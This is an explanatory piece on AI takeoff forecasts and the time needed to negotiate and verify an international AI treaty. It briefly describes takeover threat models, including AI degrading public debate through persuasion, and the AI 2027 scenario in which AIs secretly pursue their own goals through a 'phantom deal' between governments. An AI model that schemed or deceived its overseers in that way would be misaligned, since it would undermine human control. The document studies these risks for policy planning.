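# How the stages of an international AI agreement compare with modeled AI takeoff lengths

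## What are the stages of an agreement, and when does a takeoff start and end?

An international AI agreement is a commitment between governments to limit how they and the companies on their territory develop advanced AI. Proposals range from common safety standards to a halt on the largest training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is at the strict end. It proposes that states stop dangerous advances in AI until development can go ahead without a risk of catastrophe. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

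An AI takeoff is the period from a stated early milestone of AI automation to a stated later one, for example from AI that does all the coding at an AI company to superintelligence. Forecasts of its length range from a few months to more than ten years. Treaties usually take years too, and one that begins to work after takeoff has ended restrains very little. Whether an agreement could come in time therefore depends on both timetables. Comparing them is easy to get wrong because "we have an agreement" can refer to five different dates and "takeoff" to several different periods.

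### From a promise to a treaty that works

An *agreement in principle* is a public commitment by governments to a goal or to a negotiation, before any binding text exists. For example, two presidents reach this stage when they announce at a summit that their countries will negotiate limits on AI training. Their officials then have a mandate to negotiate, and companies know that limits may be coming. Nobody has a legal duty yet, and either president could drop the idea the next day and suffer only embarrassment.

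*Signature* is the signing of an agreed text, and its legal effect varies. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the rules for treaties, a signature binds a state if the text provides for it or if the negotiating governments have agreed that it should. Heads of state and foreign ministers can sign without producing written authority, so under international law two leaders could bind their countries in an afternoon.

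Most treaties require a state to ratify after signing, by formally telling the other states that it consents to be bound. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that governments use the time between signing and ratifying to seek approval at home, typically from a parliament, and to pass any laws the treaty needs. Until a state ratifies, its signature expresses a willingness to continue the process.

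Signing a treaty creates one duty immediately, even if ratification has to follow. Article 18 of the United Nations convention obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signed a cap on training runs and then rushed through a run far above the cap would struggle to justify that under Article 18. It is hard to guess how far above the cap a run would have to be to breach the article, which does not list forbidden acts.

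*Entry into force* is the date on which a treaty becomes legally binding on its parties. Negotiators can choose any date or condition, and if they choose none, the treaty enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. A state can therefore ratify a treaty and still have to wait for it to become binding. The guide to the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 36* notes that one state's consent does not bring that convention into force if more ratifications are still needed. The Vienna Convention itself took ten years and eight months to enter into force, from its opening for signature on 23 May 1969 to 27 January 1980.

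After that date, each party must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. States that stayed out have no obligations under it. Unless the parties intended otherwise, the treaty also does not apply to acts completed before it entered into force. If a company finished an enormous training run the week before, its government would not be in breach. A rule against keeping or running the resulting model could still apply, because the model would still exist.

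*Working verification* is the point at which each party can check the others' compliance well enough to rely on it. The convention's article on entry into force has no condition about inspectors, chip counts or monitoring equipment, so a treaty can be law on 1 March and remain unverifiable until the following year, or permanently. A government that cannot see what its rival's data centres are doing has to trust the rival or quietly hedge, and it will probably hedge if it expects the rival to. The date of working verification therefore matters more for a comparison with takeoff than the date of entry into force.

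States can also obey a treaty before it is in force. Article 25 of the convention allows them to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally if the text permits this or they agree to it in some other way. A state can normally end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. Governments may also simply start complying without any legal act, and they can build the inspection system while lawyers are still negotiating the text. The stages have a usual order, but a government in a hurry could run several of them at once.

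*Enforcement* means detecting a breach, deciding on a response and carrying it out while it still matters. The law of treaties gives the wronged side fairly little help with this. The convention's rules for suspending or terminating a treaty after a breach free the wronged party from its own promises but do not shut down the other side's data centre. Any stronger response has to come from the agreement's own text or from what states are able and willing to do outside it.

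### Where the takeoff clock starts and stops

A takeoff length is the time between two milestones, and forecasters choose different milestones. Some measure from when AI could readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, to when it could perform all of them. These milestones are based on what AI is capable of, and firms may take years to put that capability to use. Other forecasters use the same percentages but count only the tasks in AI research and development.

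The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, uses different start and end points. Its takeoff starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a company building advanced AI, and ends with superintelligence. The project defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition is exact but hard to measure. Between the start and end points are two other milestones, an AI that makes all human AI researchers obsolete and an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually everything cognitive. If takeoff were defined as ending at either of these, the same progress would count as a shorter takeoff. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gives a 30% chance that the full span from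 Automated Coder to superintelligence takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three years.

A hypothetical timeline shows how much the choice matters. Its months are numbered from the day two governments open talks, so months before then are negative.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Takeoff length |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 20% of AI research tasks (month −8) | AI can do all AI research tasks (month 22) | 30 months |
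| AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks (month 4) | AI can do all of the economy's cognitive tasks (month 26) | 22 months |
| Automated Coder (month 10) | Superintelligence (month 34) | 24 months |

All three lengths describe the same events. The economy-wide takeoff is shorter than the research one because, in this history, AI companies automate their own work first. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it can already do much more than a fifth of AI research, which has sped up progress. People who quote different takeoff lengths may therefore expect the same events, and those who agree on "a two-year takeoff" may still disagree widely about when superintelligence arrives.

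### The usable window

An agreement can come too late even if takeoff is far from over. The *usable window* is the part of a takeoff in which an agreement can still change the outcome. This idea follows Daniel Kokotajlo's argument in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to plan around is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. That can happen years before AI holds any political power.

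He gives three examples. First, a superhuman AI agent might still be confined to a laboratory, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals are so close to building their own that there is no time to persuade them. Second, much weaker systems might spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. Third, AI might be good at little except persuasion, but make public debate so tribal that no government takes the danger seriously.

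The last two cases would cause an agreement to fail well before superintelligence, and the persuasion case might do so before takeoff begins. These are stories, though, and Kokotajlo gives no dates or probabilities for them. An agreement could also fail because one country gains a lead so large that it sees no reason to bargain, or because copies of a dangerous model spread so widely that limiting new training runs no longer achieves much.

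Economic statistics may give no warning. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, also by Kokotajlo, argues that an AI-induced point of no return is reasonably likely to come before world output grows noticeably faster than usual. Kokotajlo concedes that the essay's arguments are inconclusive, and he thinks the point of no return is more likely to be a period of gradually declining influence than a single day. In a later review of the essay, he still held that forecasters should stop defining takeoff by growth, for instance by asking whether the world economy will double in four years before it doubles in one. If he is right, a government that waits for growth to accelerate before it negotiates will probably start too late.

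### One clock for both timetables

Treaty durations and takeoff lengths are measured from different starting points, so subtracting one from the other makes sense only if both are counted from the same date. Three dates could serve as that shared starting point.

One possible starting point is the *risk awareness moment*, which *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (Guest, 2023) defines as the point after which concern about extreme AI risk is so high that extreme measures "become possible, though not inevitable". The people who matter for a given measure must share that concern. For a treaty, they may include ministers and officials, and perhaps the public. Guest's forecast of about four years to signature for an AI agreement starts from this moment. The advantage is that the count begins when there is political will to act, but the moment is hard to date. In an interview with the career-advice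 organisation 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described governments as becoming aware gradually, which leaves no obvious date. In a fast takeoff, some groups may never reach the moment.

Guest also gives a reason to expect little time after governments become alarmed. The events most likely to frighten them are an AI-caused disaster or a display of very powerful AI, and systems capable of either may not be far from causing an existential catastrophe.

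The *opening of talks* is far easier to date, and records of past arms control negotiations usually begin there. But counting from this point makes treaties look faster than they were, because it leaves out the time governments took to start negotiating. The remaining possible starting point is the *first takeoff milestone*, such as the Automated Coder. Takeoff forecasts already count from this milestone, but governments might not notice it on the day, since a company could reach it internally without announcing it.

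Any of the three will do if both timetables use it. The condition for an agreement to come in time is then

**S + V < H + W**

S is the time from the starting date to signature, and V is the time from signature to working verification. H, the head start, is the time from the starting date to the first takeoff milestone. It is negative if takeoff begins before the starting date. W, the usable window, is the time from that milestone to the last day on which a verifiable agreement could still change the outcome. Enforcement has no separate term because W must end early enough to leave time to respond to a breach.

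In the invented history, the first milestone is the Automated Coder. The governments open talks in month 0 and sign in month 18, so S is 18. Their inspectors need another year before either government can rely on them, so V is 12. The Automated Coder arrives in month 10, so H is 10. The usable window closes 14 months later, in month 24, so W is 14. The left side (S + V) is 30 months and the right side (H + W) is 24, so the agreement is six months late. Comparing the 30 months with the arrival of superintelligence in month 34 would wrongly suggest that there were four months to spare.

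Suppose also that the risk awareness moment came six months before the talks. Changing the starting date moves both sides of the inequality equally and leaves the shortfall where it was:

| Starting date | S | V | H | W | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk awareness moment (month −6) | 24 | 12 | 16 | 14 | 6 months |
| Opening of talks (month 0) | 18 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 6 months |
| Automated Coder (month 10) | 8 | 12 | 0 | 14 | 6 months |

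Mixing figures from different rows can hide the shortfall. Comparing the 18 months to signature, counted from the talks, with the 16-month head start, counted from the risk awareness moment, brings both sides to 30 months. The shortfall disappears only because the two figures have different starting points.

The governments in the example could finish in time if they opened talks seven months sooner and negotiated at the same pace, which would raise H to 17 and leave a month to spare. They could instead build the inspection system during the talks, cutting V from 12 months to 5, which would also leave a month. A third option is an *interim pause*, a temporary halt to frontier training before a full agreement exists. It lengthens H if it comes before the milestone and W if it comes after. The scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) centers on a much larger delay of this kind,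 in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The inequality should use the takeoff length that would occur without the agreement.

Real forecasts put a range of values on each term, and the ranges may not be independent. In the AI Futures Project's model, runs where full coding automation comes early also tend to have faster takeoffs. A short head start would then usually come with a short window, so an agreement that fits comfortably when each term takes its average value could still fail when governments have the least time. Kokotajlo, who works on the model, is unsure that the correlation is real. He thinks a late takeoff might be extremely fast because so much computing power would have accumulated by then.

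## How do compute-centric models arrive at a takeoff length?

The usable window is part of the takeoff, so W cannot be longer than the takeoff. Most attempts to calculate the takeoff's length treat computing power as the main driver of AI progress. Tom Davidson set out this approach in a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. His method essentially divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) needed to get from AI that can do some of the economy's cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the world's largest training run.

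### Distance and speed in Davidson's model

Davidson measures takeoff across the whole economy, from when AI could "readily" do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily do 100%. A task counts if employers would profit from switching to AI for it and could make the switch within a year if they prioritized it. He calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. AI at that level could add something like $10 trillion a year to world output.

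Davidson's best guess is that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, though he finds anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. The evidence is indirect. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies a gap of roughly 100,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size with IQ suggest a gap closer to 100-fold.

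Much of the uncertainty is about how uneven AI's abilities are. Software that never gets tired and remembers everything might do a fifth of cognitive work while remaining very bad at the rest, in which case the gap is wide. The brain-size comparison ignores this possibility because it treats intelligence as a single scale. But a fifth of a job is hard to hand over when its tasks depend on one another. If AI has to be nearly good enough for the whole job before anyone can use it for part, the gap is narrow.

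For the speed, Davidson multiplies three quantities:

**effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent**

He expects investment to jump once companies and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth. After that, he expects world spending on AI chips to double about every three years, computing power per dollar to double every three years at first and then faster, and algorithms to double in efficiency every 2.2 years. The developer of the largest training run can also take a growing share of the world's chips, until few are left to take. Altogether, the effective compute in that run grows about fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold a year later. It grows by half a factor of ten per year on average, so four factors of ten take eight years.

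That figure assumes nobody uses the new AI to do research. Davidson's full simulation adds some bottlenecks that the simple sum leaves out, which lengthens the takeoff to about 12 years. It then accounts for AI speeding up its own development, which shortens the takeoff to about five years.

If AI takes over a share *a* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so the same staff gets through at least 1/(1−*a*) times as much work. AI can also do far more of its own tasks than people did, which helps until the tasks still done by people become the bottleneck. Under Davidson's guess about how tight that bottleneck is, the speedup is at most 1/(1−*a*)³. Automating half of research therefore speeds it up by a factor of two to eight, and automating three quarters by a factor of four to 64. A shortage of computing power for experiments can still limit progress in algorithms, however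 many AI researchers there are.

Takeoff lasts five years when every input is set to its best-guess value. When Davidson drew the inputs at random from ranges, the median fell to about three years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median fell for two reasons. First, the gap cannot be enormous if AI that can do everything takes fairly little compute to train, so the draws exclude that combination. Second, AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI is already speeding up research by the time takeoff begins. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lets anyone change the inputs and see the effect.

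### Davidson's odds, and what would shorten them

Davidson did not simply adopt the simulation's output. He adjusted it by eye for sudden jumps in capability and for delays in training and deployment, neither of which the model includes. His resulting probabilities, which assume that full automation becomes possible by 2100, were:

| What the clock measures | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
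|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of the economy's cognitive tasks | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| The economy's tasks, with a much lower training requirement | 40% | 70% | 90% |

He described these numbers as still in flux. The research takeoff is longer because its clock starts sooner.

The last row covers the computing power needed, with 2020 algorithms, to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson's median estimate was 10³⁶ operations. Takeoff would be much faster if the requirement were 10³¹, a hundred thousand times less. A low requirement limits how large the gap can be. AI also starts crossing the gap while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so a company could cross much of it just by buying or renting more chips, without waiting for better chips or algorithms.

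Events since 2023 have probably shortened the estimated takeoff. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating his model with newer data moves its median date for human-level AI from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth also closes a given gap sooner, so three years now looks like a long estimate if the gap is 10,000-fold.

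Davidson's measure of takeoff also ends before superintelligence, when AI matches human professionals. He thought superintelligence would follow in less than a year, because AI of that quality would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. An agreement meant to prevent superintelligence could count some of that extra time in W, provided its window had not already closed for one of the other reasons.

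### Letting the economy pay for it

Davidson fixes the growth of human investment in advance, using a set of guesses, while Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes investment respond to what AI earns. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in chips, AI research and other capital. Investment buys effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks and produce more output, some of which is reinvested. Building factories and data centres quickly costs extra in this model, and tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back growth.

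Users of *GATE* can also make investors uncertain about how much computing power full automation will take. These investors would presumably spend more cautiously, making takeoff more gradual. The takeoff length therefore depends on the user's settings. The AI Futures Project reports that *GATE* puts human-level AI in 2034 with the median settings.

*GATE* leaves out some things that could slow AI down, such as shortages of training data, and treats the list of tasks in the economy as fixed. The AI Futures Project points out that neither Davidson nor the *GATE* team claims to model the period after full automation of AI research well. That period could be most of what matters for a takeoff that starts with the Automated Coder.

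### Can software speed itself up?

Building chip factories takes years, so a takeoff of a few months is much easier to imagine if AI can keep improving its own software on existing chips. This is called a software intelligence explosion. Whether it happens depends on whether better AI speeds up research enough to make up for the fact that each improvement takes more research than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

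Suppose AI does all the research and nothing else limits it. Let *r* be the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research ever done doubles. The next doubling of software then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the previous one, and researchers who are now twice as fast carry it out. Each doubling therefore takes

**b = 2^(1/r − 1)**

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, *b* is below 1 and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

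Small differences in *b* have enormous effects. Imagine that the first doubling takes six months and that superintelligence is ten doublings away. These are invented numbers, but the arithmetic is easy to check:

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long as the last | 19 months |
| As long as the last | 5 years |
| 1.2 times as long as the last | 13 years |

All three cases look identical for the first six months. After a year, the fastest and slowest differ by only a few months of progress. A government watching from outside could have trouble telling which case it was in until much of the window had passed.

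Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson continued this work, mainly uses *r* to answer the question. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden look at how much less computing power AI needs each year to reach the same performance, then raise the estimate to allow for new capabilities. Davidson's 2023 report had already used a figure of about 1.25 software doublings for each doubling of research spending, which the formula converts to a *b* of 0.87, a mild acceleration. But the formula ignores the shortage of computing power for experiments, which might be enough to turn an acceleration into a slowdown.

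### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model is meant to account for that shortage directly. Once AI does all the coding, a company can produce experiments faster than it can run them, so further speedups in coding help less and less. Choosing better experiments helps more. The AI Futures Project calls the skill of setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results "research taste".

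The project's model has three stages. In the first, AI progresses to the Automated Coder, a milestone the project dates by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it equals that of the best human researcher and AI can do all AI research without people. In the third, AI advances to superintelligence and then towards the limits of intelligence. The takeoff consists of the second and third stages.

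Whether the takeoff is fast depends heavily on whether there is a "taste-only singularity", a feedback loop in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, without more chips or better coding. This depends on three inputs: how much more valuable top researchers' experiments are than those of typical researchers, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Eli Lifland's median inputs in December 2025, each doubling would have taken 20% longer than the last. But doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations, and in 17% they accelerated at least as sharply as in the model behind the earlier *AI 2027* scenario.

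Growth in computing power makes the slower takeoffs shorter than they would be with taste alone. Takeoff from Automated Coder to superintelligence took under a year in 26% of Lifland's runs of the model and under three years in 43%. His own odds are higher, at 30% and 60%, because the model leaves out automated chip design and production, and because companies with abundant AI labour might switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. The increase from 43% to 60% makes a takeoff of under three years more likely than not in his forecast. Kokotajlo also shifted his forecast towards faster takeoffs, although he trusts the model less on takeoff length than on arrival dates.

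The project's 2026 forecasts cover a shorter stretch, from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reports medians of nine to 18 months for this stretch. In the slowest tenth of outcomes, it takes at least 3.6 years in one forecast and at least 15.5 years in another. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the project's figure of 1.5 years for the same stretch at full speed, which is the longest of these medians. That figure gives little information about the slow cases, which would leave much more time to build a working treaty.

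### New evidence on the inputs that matter most

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how fast AI's research taste improves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it. AI models and human experts were given the same eight research problems and the same 40 hours of computing time on one advanced chip. They only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. A model that matched the best human's score with half the computing time was counted as having twice the taste.

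The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 on this measure, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Leading models' scores had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's inputs from August 2026, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88% and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

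One new number from eight tasks moved the forecast by a year and a half. Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations, and there are good reasons for caution. The test leaves out the choice of which problems to work on, arguably the most important part of taste, and the calculation assumes that this part improves as fast as the part the test measures. Real AI research also uses far more chips and rarely has a quick, reliable score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the measured taste of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Their checks also found no submission with a truly new idea. A second measure, the quality of the final result regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

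*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), written by economists and AI researchers and published a few weeks earlier, is more cautious. It models AI progress as a network of feedback loops and multiplies the strength of the links around each loop. As a simplified illustration, if a 10% gain in capability brings enough extra research to produce another 5%, the effect dies away, but if it produces another 12%, the effect builds on itself. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. The paper also considers the possibility that AI becomes very good at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. In that case, a takeoff in research might run well ahead of one in the economy.

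According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the feedback loop sustains itself only if research effort rises by more than 15.4% for each point that AI gains on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it rises by about 9%, but their estimate leaves out research taste. Adding the *TasteVal* result would push the loop over the threshold for most of the range they consider plausible, but only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of the assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. So even if the *TasteVal* trend is entirely right, the explosion has not necessarily begun. It would begin somewhere on the way to full automation, which is roughly where the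 Automated Coder clock starts.

### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, February 2026) uses eight. METR measures what AI systems can do. Kwa's main criticism of the larger model is that it is too sensitive to one input, which controls whether each doubling in the length of coding tasks AI can handle is easier than the last. Changing that input can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, which would add 21 years to the head start H and matter more than any dispute over takeoff length.

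In Kwa's version, the rate at which software improves is

**(L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · A^(1 − β)**

where L is human labour, C is computing power, A is the current efficiency of software and *f* is the share of AI research that AI has automated. As *f* rises, people crowd into the remaining tasks, and L/(1−*f*) measures how much labour each of those tasks gets. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, while β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, so it approaches 100% without ever arriving.

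Going from 50% to 99% automation gives each remaining task 50 times as much human labour, but the exponent on labour, α, is small. With α at 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, the extra labour raises research output only 2.2-fold. Most of the remaining growth has to come from more computing power and better software. Even so, Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and he suspects that any reasonable model would have superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or governments or companies deliberately slow it.

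Kwa says his model forecasts when AI will automate research and is not a model of takeoff, because it doesn't represent research taste separately and so can't capture further acceleration from superhuman taste. Its inputs still allow a rough estimate of how long the automation phase lasts. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes a thousandfold to 240-million-fold increase in effective compute, depending on how easily better AI turns into more automation. At Kwa's starting rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year (fivefold from software efficiency and 2.6-fold from computing power), so this phase would last between 2.7 and 7.5 years. That range is this reference's own calculation, and it ignores both the acceleration from automation and the later slowdown in chips that Kwa assumes.

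That result is close to Davidson's five-year median for the takeoff in AI research, even though the model behind it uses different equations and newer data. The similarity gives only limited reassurance, because both results depend mainly on a guess about how much effective compute separates partial automation from nearly full automation.

### A takeoff to work out by hand

Gan's paper contains a takeoff equation short enough to solve on paper. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and he uses it to study when rivals would keep to an agreement to pause AI. Capability F runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that surpasses top human experts, and it grows each month at the rate

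**θ · e^(ρF) · √(xK)**

K is a company's computing power, which starts at 1 and doubles every six months, and *x* is the share it uses to make AI more capable, here one half. Because of the square root, quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research. Setting ρ to ln 10 makes research ten times as productive at the end of takeoff as at the start, for the same computing power. The constant θ = 0.017463 sets the starting speed.

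To find the length, collect the terms with F on one side and add up the progress over time. Capability reaches F in the month *t* that satisfies

**(1 − 10^(−F)) / ln 10 = 0.012348 × (12 / ln 2) × (2^(t/12) − 1)**

where 0.012348 is θ times the square root of one half. For F = 1 the left side is 0.391, which makes 2^(t/12) equal to 2.83 and *t* equal to 18 months. For F = ½ the same steps give about 15 months. Half of the climb therefore happens in the last three months. After a full year, two thirds of the way through, F is only 0.29, and officials who judged the danger by progress so far would badly underestimate it.

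The 18 months is an input. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose θ to reproduce it, and he describes the whole calibration as illustrative. The equation is useful for seeing what happens when something changes. Two forces drive the acceleration, growing computing power and AI's growing contribution to research, and each can be switched off in turn (this reference's own arithmetic):

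| | AI speeds up research | AI gives no extra speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power doubles every six months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Computing power stays constant | 32 months | 81 months |

An agreement that froze computing power on the day the Automated Coder arrived would thus stretch an 18-month takeoff to about 32 months, giving inspectors and negotiators about 14 more months. The takeoff would still finish, because AI would go on improving its successors on existing chips.

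By the same arithmetic, a freeze in month 6 gives a total of 23 months and a freeze in month 12 gives 19. Waiting a year eliminates nearly all of the extra time because most of the chips needed for the last part of the takeoff are installed by then.

The benefit also depends on how long the takeoff would have lasted anyway. Gan reruns his model with a 36-month takeoff as a slow case. Keeping the other values and refitting θ for different lengths gives these results for a freeze on the first day (again this reference's own arithmetic):

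| Takeoff without a freeze | Takeoff with computing power frozen at the start |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 17 months |
| 18 months | 32 months |
| 36 months | 121 months |

A freeze on new chips delays a slow takeoff much more than a fast one, because more of the progress in a slow takeoff has to come from new chips. The formula is implausible for very slow takeoffs, however. It gives a delay of more than a thousand years for a ten-year takeoff, because it assumes that computing power would otherwise have doubled twenty times and that nothing else could replace it. For a one-year takeoff, which is within the formula's plausible range, a freeze adds only five months, although this is the case in which negotiators would need the time most.

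## How long is takeoff in the scenarios, and who expects it to be slower?

Models produce a range of takeoff lengths, while a scenario uses one length and dates its events, so readers can see what governments are doing each month. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival that has stolen one of its AI models.

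### Nine months in *AI 2027*

The takeoff in *AI 2027* starts with a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of the best human coder on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. This is a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder, so the clock starts somewhat later. In the ending where the race continues, the AI Futures Project dates the milestones as follows:

| Milestone | Date | Months since the first |
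|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 0 |
| AI that does the same for all AI research tasks | August 2027 | 5 |
| AI vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 | 8 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 9 |

In March, OpenBrain's AI workforce matches 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments still need computing power and the AI's research taste is still weak. The speedup reaches 10x in June, 25x in August and about 50x in September. Adding these up month by month gives roughly nine years of ordinary algorithmic progress by the end of September. Overall AI progress speeds up less, because about half of it normally comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate.

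Diplomacy barely starts in those nine months. OpenBrain briefs the government in February, before the takeoff begins, and by May the president's advisers agree that human-level AI is probably imminent. The White House grasps what is happening only in August, five months into the takeoff, and diplomats then consider what an arms control treaty might look like. American officials prefer to extend their lead, and Chinese overtures fail. If talks had opened that August, the two governments would have had at most the remaining four months to sign an agreement and get verification working.

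The two countries do make a deal in 2028, after superintelligence. Eli Lifland calls it a "phantom deal" in *50* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research. The AIs on both sides secretly have their own goals, which the deal serves.

The nine months came more from the writers' judgement than from a calculation. Lifland explains that the team wrote the first draft in early 2024 and changed little afterwards, because making the takeoff twice as fast or slow would have meant a lot of rewriting. The team used its takeoff forecast mainly to space the milestones. In a passage that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the team called the progress over 2027 roughly its median guess but thought it could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, so a year of progress could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

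The team also tried to write an ending in which a slowdown lasted long enough to make AI safe even if that took much more than two or three months. Lifland says they struggled to find geopolitical assumptions that would make that ending realistic.

### How the forecasts have moved since

Most of the later revisions concern when takeoff starts. When *AI 2027* came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028, and Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model did.

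About two years of that shift came from correcting the estimate of how much AI helps with research before it can do all the coding. The old model implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, even though ideas get harder to find. It also had a bug that overstated how much AIs between today's systems and the superhuman coder would contribute.

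The new model also had a slower median takeoff, although it still gave a 38% chance of one as fast as the old median. Its estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste was lower. In an interview recorded before *AI 2040* came out, Lifland gave a median of two years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, and an 80th percentile of ten years or perhaps a bit more.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published a post on the AI Futures Project's blog grading the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's nine-month takeoff would last about 14 months, but most of the graded progress happened before AI contributed much to research, so the grade is better evidence of when takeoff will start than of how long it will last. Their estimate of how much AI sped up research is more relevant to takeoff's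 length, because that speedup drives the feedback loop behind the nine-month figure. They estimated that the speedup was only 17% of what they had predicted.

The dates have since moved earlier again. In an update after *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project said its timelines were slightly shorter and that it was somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had been 2029. By July 2026, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he expected AI to automate all AI research, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, by the end of 2028.

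### The path without a deal in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* is mostly about an international agreement, but it also puts superintelligence in 2030 without one. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, so the date is mainly a baseline for the plan.

The takeoff on that path seems to last between one and two years. Axios' *First look* quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, as saying that the plan would spread development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". Kokotajlo's forecasts suggest a slightly longer takeoff. He expects full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, and the AI Futures Model with his August 2026 inputs had a median of mid-2030 for superintelligence. That gap is about 18 months, and it starts from a later milestone than the Automated Coder.

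The takeoff in the AI Futures Project's 2026 worked example, the basis for Gan's equation, also lasts 18 months, but the example ends when AI surpasses top human experts. Lifland's median was 15 months to reach that point and 24 months to reach superintelligence, so a government that wanted to prevent superintelligence might have some months beyond the 18.

A takeoff that follows a failed agreement could be much shorter. Kokotajlo worries that if a deal held for years and then collapsed, companies would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. In Gan's equation, starting with ten times the computing power cuts the 18 months to about eight, and a hundred times cuts them to about three. These rough figures suggest that a second attempt at an agreement would have far less time than the first.

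### Why the feedback loop might be weak

A takeoff of a year or two requires AI to speed up AI research a great deal. The technology writer Ramez Naam questions how strong that effect is in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). On his reading, performance on OpenAI's real research tasks has been flat. If he is right, a company could automate all its coding and still have to wait for people to work out which experiments are worth running.

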